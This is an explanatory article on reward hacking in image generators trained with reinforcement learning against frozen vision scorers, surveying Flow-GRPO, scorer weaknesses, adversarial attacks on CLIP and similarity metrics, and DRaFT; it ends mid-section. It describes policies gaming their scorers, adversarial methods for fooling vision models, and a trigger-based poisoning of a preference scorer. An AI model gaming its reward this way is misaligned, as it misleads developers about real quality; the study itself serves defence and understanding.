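# How trained models exploit frozen perception models that serve as reward judges

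## How frozen vision models are used to reward other models

An image generator usually trains first on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes pictures, each picture gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Researchers train video generators, models that write drawing code, and some software agents in much the same way.

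The scores usually come from a neural network already trained on a related task, such as matching pictures with captions or finding objects in photographs, because a training run needs a great many ratings and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The network is called "frozen" because its weights stay fixed while the generator trains on its scores.

Scoring a generator's pictures with a frozen vision model works well enough to be standard practice, but a recurring problem is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the pictures get no better or get worse. The model's scores match people's judgments of many ordinary pictures, but not of every picture a generator could make. Training pushes the generator towards whatever scores highly, including pictures the model overrates.

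In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The frozen scorer is the network that rates the policy's output. Training maximises the proxy reward, a number that stands in for the true reward, which is what people want from the output.

### One prompt through the training loop

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a loop that many later projects have adopted. Given a prompt such as "a photo of four giraffes", the generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. It makes a group of 24 pictures for each prompt. The pictures differ because the method adds a little fresh noise at every step, which also makes it possible to calculate each step's probability.

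An object detector then counts the giraffes in each picture, and a simple rule turns the count into a reward:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{found}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

Four giraffes earn 1 and three earn 0.75. Training does not use this number directly. It uses the advantage, which measures how a picture did against the rest of its group. The formula comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models:

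$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group. With four pictures instead of 24, the sum looks like this:

| Picture | Giraffes found | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

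The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The update makes the denoising steps that led to A and B more probable and those that led to D less probable. C contributes nothing. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from shifting these probabilities. The loop then moves on to the next prompt.

Suppose two of the giraffes in picture B share a leg. The detector still counts four, so B gets the same advantage as A, and the update reinforces everything about B, including the shared leg. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences in scores, so they can produce advantages as large as those from substantial differences.

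The loop has spread quickly. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers related to Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, covering images, video, speech, 3D models and robot control. The generic training algorithm in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has essentially the same steps.

### What the scorers measure

Several of the scorers rest on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pictures with their captions from the internet. CLIP is a pair of networks. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding) and the other does the same for a text. During training the two networks processed batches of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. The training objective pulled the vectors of true pairs into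 similar directions and pushed the vectors of all the mismatched pairs apart. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the picture vector $v$ and the caption vector $c$:

$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and caption embeddings into a rating. They set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by 2.5, because the cosines they observed ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. When they compared true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87% of the time. This makes CLIPScore a decent judge of ordinary photographs. But CLIP's training only required it to pick the right caption out of a batch, and whether a hand has five fingers seldom helps with that. The CLIP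 version that Hessel and colleagues used also takes in images of only 224 by 224 pixels.

An aesthetic predictor is a small model that scores an image's aesthetic quality from the vector CLIP produces for it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used one from the LAION project, trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. As *ReNO* (2024) points out, this predictor does not receive the prompt, so it does not penalize an attractive image for showing the wrong thing.

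Preference scorers learn from choices between pictures. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a website where people typed prompts and picked the better of two results, then adjusted CLIP on more than half a million of these choices. Their scorer, PickScore, gives each picture a number $s$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers picture 1 to picture 2 is

$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

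PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing (above half because ties earn partial credit). Kirstain and colleagues reasonably call this superhuman, but PickScore's choice still differed from the user's on a large share of pairs.

Two other preference scorers, ImageReward and the HPS series, appear often in the literature. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained its scorer on 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the third version in the HPS series, collected 1.17 million comparisons. Ma and colleagues object that the earlier scorers learned mostly from the output of Stable Diffusion and related models, so nobody had established how well they work on other images. This problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where the policy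 keeps drifting away from the kind of picture that annotators compared.

Other scorers check specific features of a picture. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) uses object detectors to test whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, position and colour, and Flow-GRPO uses these tests as rewards for prompts like the giraffe example. Some detectors, including *Grounding DINO* (Liu, 2023), accept object names as text. For prompts that ask for a sign with certain words on it, Flow-GRPO reads the sign with optical character recognition (OCR). It divides the number of single-character corrections needed by the length of the requested text, then subtracts the result from 1, so a sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN earns 0.75.

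| Scorer | Takes in | Returns | What it was trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | a picture and a text | similarity of their vectors | telling true picture-caption pairs from false ones |
| Aesthetic predictor | a picture, without its prompt | a rating, roughly 1 to 10 | predicting people's ratings |
| Preference scorer (PickScore, ImageReward, HPS) | a picture and its prompt | a number with meaning only in comparison | predicting which picture people choose |
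| Object detector | a picture, sometimes with object names | boxes, labels, confidence values | locating objects in photographs |
| Text reader (OCR) | a picture | a string of characters | transcribing text in images |
| Depth estimator | a picture or video frame | a relative or absolute distance for each pixel | predicting measured or computer-rendered depth |
| Similarity network (LPIPS, DreamSim, DINO) | two pictures | how far apart their features lie | LPIPS and DreamSim: agreeing with people about which pictures look alike; DINO: giving matching features to different crops of one picture |
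| VLM judge | a picture and a question or instruction | words, or the probability of an answer | answering questions about pictures |

Some of these models need a further step before they yield a reward. A depth map has to be compared with another depth map, and a similarity network needs a reference picture. A VLM judge (a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and replies in text) can produce a reward in several ways. Black and colleagues had the model LLaVA describe each picture and based the reward on how closely the description matched the prompt in meaning. Others ask the VLM a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

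Since each scorer covers so little, developers often add several together. The usual composite reward for a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(x, c) = \sum_{k} w_k \, r_k(x, c)$$

where $r_k$ is the output of scorer $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Liu, He and Li describe a variant that computes the advantage separately for each scorer and then takes the weighted sum of the advantages, which keeps a scorer with a wide numerical range from drowning out the rest. The nominal weights are in any case a poor guide to which scorer ends up steering the policy.

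### Two routes from the score to the policy

The giraffe loop uses the scorer as a black box: a picture goes in, a number comes out. Black and colleagues' method DDPO, an early one of this type for diffusion models, follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

in which $x_t$ is the picture at denoising step $t$, $x_0$ is the finished picture and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from anything at all. Black and colleagues even trained a generator to make pictures whose JPEG files were small.

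The alternative is to backpropagate through the scorer. Because the scorer is a neural network, one can calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the score, and from that how to adjust the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues do this with a procedure called ReFL, which runs most of a 40-step generation, stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture from there and adjusts the weights to raise its ImageReward score. They chose late steps because scores were uniformly low before step 15 and separated good pictures from bad only after about step 30. They also kept training on the original objective alongside the score, to prevent the generator from rapidly overfitting to the scorer.

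Sampling can only reinforce images the policy has already produced, whereas a gradient points towards higher scores even in directions the policy has never tried. People use the same gradient calculation to construct images that deliberately fool classifiers. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. The hypothesis is plausible, but Flow-GRPO's results show that sampling methods can also lead to reward hacking.

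### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model, which serves as the reference. (KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

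where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, draw out what it implies for two pictures. Call the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second their odds, and let $\Delta R$ be the first picture's score minus the second's. Then

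$$\text{odds}_{\text{optimal}} = \text{odds}_{\text{reference}} \times e^{\Delta R / \beta}$$

If the reference model makes two pictures equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.01$. If the reference model makes one picture a million times less often than another, the optimal policy makes both equally often once the rarer one scores $13.8\beta$ higher, which is 0.69 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.14 at $\beta = 0.01$. A scorer's mistake about pictures that the reference model almost never makes can therefore dominate the output if the mistake is large compared with $\beta$. These figures describe the exact optimum. GRPO rescales the rewards and training stops well short of the optimum, so the figures indicate little more than the direction of the effect.

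Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty. On the GenEval tasks, where the detector supplies the reward, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% either way. DeQA, an image-quality model not used in training, scored the original generator 4.07, the one trained with the penalty 4.01, and the one trained without it 2.77. When PickScore supplied the reward, the quality ratings held up even without the penalty, but the pictures for any one prompt became nearly identical. They suspect that quality seemed to hold up because PickScore overlaps with the metrics used to measure it. Training takes longer with the penalty, and they still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts when using it.

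### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost no proxy meets that condition, so the definition is of limited use for telling good proxies from bad ones.

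Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure against a starting point instead. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. They first require that the proxy be a reasonable one, meaning that $\tilde{R}$ and $R$ correlate positively on the behaviour of a base policy. The proxy is then hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R) \quad \text{for some} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

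At least one policy that is optimal for the proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. One example is a traffic simulation in which average speed is the proxy for short journeys. Among human drivers, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. The trained cars raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers on the ramps never arrived.

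The definition comes with a bound that says how far a rising score deserves trust. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and $r$ as the correlation between them,

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where the $\Delta$s are the gains over the base policy and $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. If $r$ is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 4, the proxy has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true gain. A weaker correlation or a longer move raises that threshold.

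He and colleagues apply the definition to image generators, with the reference model as the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also restates the definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse's. By this standard, the Flow-GRPO run without a penalty looks like reward hacking, provided DeQA is a fair stand-in for the true reward. Some stand-in is always needed because nobody can compute the true reward for images, so experimenters approximate it with human raters or a scorer not used in training. They also tend to use the term "reward hacking" more loosely, for any run in which the score rises while quality stays the same.

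### Three ways a score can mislead

The definition identifies a bad outcome without explaining how the policy got there, and the remedies depend on the explanation.

Sometimes the policy finds an adversarial feature, a pattern that strongly changes the scorer's output but lacks the meaning the scorer is supposed to measure. For example, a faint texture might shift CLIP's vector for a picture towards "giraffe" even though a person sees no giraffe in it.

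A legible shortcut also earns undeserved reward, but a person looking at the picture can recognise and name the trick. For example, a generator that cannot draw four giraffes might paint the words "four giraffes" on a wall, and a scorer that responds to written words may rate the picture highly.

The shared leg in picture B is a blind spot, a kind of flaw that the scorer does not register. The detector correctly counted four giraffes, so a more accurate counter would not help. Because the leg neither raised nor lowered the policy's reward, flaws of this kind can accumulate as a side effect of whatever does earn reward.

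A rough way to tell them apart is to remove the suspicious feature from the picture and score the picture again. If the score doesn't change, the feature sits in a blind spot. If the score drops, the feature was raising the reward, and the next step is to check whether a person shown both versions can say why. The cases in the later sections are sorted this way, though a single training run can show more than one kind.

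## What adversarial-example research shows about frozen vision models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples is about classifiers and motivated by security, but the same methods can make a scoring model give an input a high score.

An attack's budget limits how much it can alter each colour value in an image. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every one of them by up to four levels. People hardly notice a change of that size.

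### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$, and the attacker adds a change $\eta$:

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation that increases the score most is $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, which raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

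A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each input moves by 1/255, the score moves by

$$\frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

although each input contributes only about 0.00004. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, a random change would typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A scorer can therefore look perfectly stable when engineers test it with noise and still be very unstable in one particular direction.

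For a neural network, the gradient replaces the weights. The fast gradient sign method computes the change $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the classifier's training loss and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change to each pixel. An attack on a reward uses the score in place of $J$. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the full brightness range, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Most later attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of this kind and trims the total change back to the limit after each step.

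The linear explanation is at best an incomplete account of real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced where a network passes from one linear piece to the next, and found more of these crossings along attack directions than along random ones. That contradicts the premise that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around each picture. The point about dimension still holds, because an attacker with 150,528 inputs can make many small contributions add up.

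### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Why would a network put weight on such directions at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that doing so makes it more accurate. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does when an attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

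$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favors robust features over non-robust ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier put it in the next class, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, all the new labels look wrong, with dogs marked as frogs, for example. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still got 43.7% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When the researchers chose the new class at random instead,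 it got 63.3% right. The alterations must have carried information that also holds for unaltered photographs.

Several replies appeared within months. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of accuracy in the random-class version, but found no such leakage in the fixed-class version. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a completely mislabelled training set can produce a working classifier even when the pictures are unaltered, and argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from errors.

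In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that contain no useful features. His method fools one network while steering a group of similar networks towards the right answer. A classifier trained on the resulting pictures got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right.

He also showed that wrong labels in the training data can make a network vulnerable to small changes in its input. His toy task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and tolerates changes of up to 0.9 in each pixel value. A network that had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. This may matter for preference scorers, whose training data contain many disagreements between people.

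*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are not artefacts of the dataset.

The two camps are describing attacks of different sizes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked one network and checked whether the altered pictures also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starts. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the copies, which indicates that they exploited quirks of the one network. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%, because the larger budget let the attacks use features that all the copies had learned. A policy can alter images far more than that, so it will probably find shared features too.

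Their results also show the limits of cropping, rotating or recolouring a suspicious picture slightly and scoring it again, a check that takes little compute. Standard attacks kept the wrong label 95% of the time under this check. It worked better against attacks built to exploit accidental quirks of a single network, about 86% of which went back to the original label.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

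The main general defence is adversarial training, which creates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version of adversarial training, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, as expected from the arithmetic above.

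Adversarial training protects less well against larger attacks. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 61.6% of attacked pictures at an attack size of 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. On unaltered pictures, it scored 87.8%, compared with 94.1% for the standard network.

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The scorer rates many copies of the picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average becomes the score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a change of Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$ can raise an average score $s$ to at most

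$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The catch is that small changes to many pixels add up to a long $\delta$. Moving all 150,528 inputs by 1/255 gives a length of about 1.5. Even with $\sigma = 1$, noise as large as the whole range of pixel values, the guarantee would allow a score of 0.5 to rise to 0.94. The picture would be unrecognisable under that much noise.

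### Attacks on similarity metrics and CLIP

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. In their test, a metric compares a reference picture with two candidates and must pick the one that people found more similar to it. The attacker may alter the reference by up to 4/255. They ran the test on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic pictures that differ in things like pose, colour and number of objects, and on BAPPS, a set of small image patches with various distortions.

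| Metric | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS (LPIPS with adversarial training) | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, version most robust on NIGHTS | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
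| The same, then trained on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so without a defence the attacker controls the answer almost completely.

The CLIP rows at the bottom come from a method called TeCoA, which runs adversarial training on labelled photographs. Another method, FARE, needs no labels. It adjusts the image encoder $\phi$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \right\|_2^2$$

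so that an altered picture keeps roughly the vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. A FARE encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder, which means it could replace CLIP in an existing reward. It was slightly less robust than TeCoA on NIGHTS.

Adversarial fine-tuning also brought the metrics closer to human judgment on unaltered pictures, which is unusual. Croce and colleagues suspect this happens because the fine-tuning suppresses meaningless features. But the best accuracy on attacked BAPPS patches was about 30%, worse than guessing, and large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. The same encoders also became less accurate at classifying pictures by comparing them with text, and a reward for following the prompt depends on such comparisons.

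Later work faces the same trade-off. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the defence to CLIP's text encoder and again reports some loss of performance on unaltered pictures. Protecting the text encoder matters less when CLIP serves as a reward, since an image policy cannot rewrite its prompt. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still describes CLIP as highly vulnerable. It attributes part of the problem to the usual practice of fine-tuning on a classification dataset, which weakens the encoder and produces robustness that transfers poorly to other data. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tests its defence on ImageNet and 14 other datasets, with a standard perturbation budget of only 1/255 and some larger budgets.

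*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often alter which of two images a metric like LPIPS rates as closer to a reference. *BiRQA* (2026) trains such metrics, including LPIPS, with a newer form of adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this improves accuracy on BAPPS modestly over other defences, by 0.02 to 0.1.

*LipSim* (2023) introduces a metric of the same name whose output cannot change faster than its input. This makes it possible to calculate how much the input can change with a guarantee that a given judgment will stay the same. One version agreed with people on 83% of unaltered NIGHTS comparisons. The guarantee covered 65% of comparisons for the smallest input changes tested and 21% for the largest.

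Rewards more often use CLIP to compare a picture with a text. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single picture that would match the titles of ten famous paintings. They started from random pixels and repeatedly raised whichever of the ten similarities was lowest. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The artificial picture, which looks like none of them, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten.

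One proposed explanation is that CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in somewhat separate regions, so even a perfect match reaches a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Scores can therefore go well above those of any real picture. A policy in training can keep raising its score long after its pictures fit the prompt as well as any real picture could.

### Attacks on quality predictors, preference scorers and depth estimators

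Generated pictures have no undistorted original to compare against, so a reward for image quality needs a predictor that works without one. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) argues that the missing reference makes these predictors particularly easy to manipulate. It tries to make them more stable by changing the network's design, partly because adversarial training takes much longer. *SEGA* (2025) presents an attack on such predictors that transfers from other models, so it needs no access to the target's weights.

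The evidence on preference scorers is less direct. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) corrupts the training comparisons, not the test pictures, so that the scorer favours a chosen concept whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. On a measure where 0.5 means no preference, the corrupted scorers approached or reached 1. This shows how much a scorer depends on its training data, but it is little evidence of how scorers respond to small changes in pictures. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, and nothing in that training would have removed CLIP's weaknesses.

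Stereo depth estimators calculate distance by matching points between a left and a right view. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) attacked nine of them with a printed patch covering about 9.4% of the image. The patch is plainly visible because the attack limits its area, not how much each pixel can change.

PatchHunter searches for adversarial patches without using gradients from the depth model. It describes a patch by nine attributes, including shape, holes, repetition, colour, texture and blur, which give about 44,000 possible designs. A small policy picks a design, the program pastes it into driving scenes, and the depth model's error becomes the policy's reward. The error is the share of patch pixels where the estimated offset between the two views is wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. After 800 rounds, the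 best designs produced errors between 0.62 and 0.90 on scenes not used in the search.

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a frozen vision model supplying the reward, except that the researchers wanted the vision model to fail. Most winning designs combine dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges. Repeated blocks give the estimator many equally good matches, and holes break its assumption that neighbouring points lie at similar distances. Because the designs are easy to understand, they are closer to legible shortcuts than to adversarial features, in the terms introduced earlier.

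As a defence, Liu, Kuang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the estimators on randomly generated patches with those attributes. Errors on the old designs fell from above 0.7 to between 0.01 and 0.05. When they ran the search again on the fine-tuned estimators, they found new designs with errors around 0.3, which is an improvement, but a much smaller one than tests on the old designs alone would have suggested.

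### When one attack fools several models

An attack transfers when an image made to fool one model also fools another that wasn't used to make it. If exploits transfer easily between scorers, adding a second scorer to a reward gives little protection.

Attacks often transfer between models with the same data and architecture. In Nakkiran's experiments, 52.1% of standard attacks with perturbations of size 8/255 also made a freshly trained copy of the network predict the same wrong class, compared with 0.8% of his specially constructed attacks. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that transferred attacks most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures. Both results fit the idea that attacks transfer through features the models share.

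Whether an attack transfers between models seems to depend more on how they were trained than on their architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that attacks transferred readily between three different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between a network trained on labels and one with the same architecture trained by contrastive learning, a family of methods that includes CLIP's.

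Li and colleagues also took non-robust features from a network trained on labels and tested how much other training methods could learn from them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training on labels recovered 64.5% of its usual accuracy from these features alone, compared with 14.1% for a diffusion model and 7.4% for contrastive learning. They conclude that such features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

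This suggests that CLIPScore and PickScore make a poor pair, since one derives from the other, and that an object detector would be more independent. The experiments used small networks and small images, so the exact rates won't carry over.

A test by Croce and colleagues supports the claim about shared origins. The LAION project filters unsafe pictures with a small classifier on top of CLIP's image vectors, much like the aesthetic predictor that often serves as a reward. Croce's team attacked CLIP with pixel changes of at most 8/255, without using the classifier. The share of unsafe pictures the classifier caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%.

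Pixel attacks on depth estimators transferred poorly from one estimator to another. Liu, Kuang and colleagues optimised patches against each of their nine estimators and tested them on the other eight, for a total of 72 pairs. The error stayed below 0.1 in 85% to 100% of the pairs, depending on which stage of the estimator they attacked. Optimising against several estimators at once did not improve transfer.

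PatchHunter's designs did much better, with an error that never stayed below 0.1 and exceeded 0.5 in 60% of the pairs. They also disrupted three classical stereo algorithms that involve no learning. All these systems rely on similar assumptions about how two views match, so a pattern that violates those assumptions disrupts all of them. Using scorers with different architectures or training data does not protect against this kind of exploit.

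Poor transfer also gives less protection when every scorer is part of the reward. DreamSim joins the features of three separately trained encoders, two versions of CLIP and one of DINO, and the attack still reduced it to 0.5%. The attack optimised against all three together, so it did not need a pattern that transferred from one encoder to the others. A policy trained on a composite reward also optimises against all of its scorers together.

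### Where a policy differs from an attacker

An attacker edits a finished picture and has to stay close to it, whereas a policy has no original to constrain it, and even a KL penalty doesn't limit how far the pixels may move. A defence that holds against pixel changes of up to 4/255 therefore gives no guarantee for the pictures a policy will eventually produce. The exploit can also be visible, since the reward contains no penalty for looking strange.

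Adversarial fine-tuning may still help when changes to an image exceed the limit used in training. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it without any such limit to bring its CLIP vector as close as possible to that of a chosen photograph. This produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable likeness of the photograph with the fine-tuned version. They present this as an illustration and did not measure the effect, but the process resembles a generator following a scorer's gradient.

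A policy's task is harder in other ways. An attacker can take a hundred or more steps on each picture and find a different alteration every time, but a policy has a single set of weights and must produce its exploit across thousands of prompts. The pattern must therefore work almost anywhere. Such patterns exist, since PatchHunter's designs worked in new scenes and one picture matched ten titles.

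A policy also starts out generating fairly natural pictures and may almost never produce fine adversarial noise. Stable Diffusion uses a decoder to turn a compact code into pixels. In a relevant test, Freiberger and colleagues searched for codes whose decoded pictures would match all ten titles. The search used no gradients and took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each. The result scored between 0.32 and 0.38, far below the 0.54 they reached by optimizing pixels directly, but about level with or above the best real paintings. They left out the denoising process, which pulls a real generator towards natural pictures, so this would have been harder for a policy.

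Researchers usually count an attack as a success only if it changes the model's decision. But a policy benefits from any increase in reward, and GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so an alteration too weak to count as a successful attack could still be worth learning.

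## Image generators trained along a scorer's gradient

Backpropagating through a frozen scorer is the way of training on it that is most similar to an adversarial attack. The difference is that training changes the generator's weights instead of one picture's pixels, so it affects every picture the generator makes afterwards.

### How DRaFT works

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their method DRaFT. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each training step, the generator takes a prompt and some random noise and runs its usual 50 denoising steps. A decoder turns the result into pixels, and the scorer rates the picture. Backpropagation then runs the other way, from the score to the pixels and back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights $\theta$:

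$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r$$

The last factor is the pixel gradient, which the fast gradient sign method also uses. The factor before it describes how the finished picture $x_0$ changes with the generator's weights. The product excludes pixel changes that the generator cannot make, so training follows the attack direction only as far as the generator can reproduce it.

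Clark and colleagues keep the original weights $W_0$ fixed and train a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer then computes $W_0 x + BAx$ instead of $W_0 x$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. This saves memory and lets them adjust the effect of training afterwards, because multiplying $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model partway between the old one and the new one.

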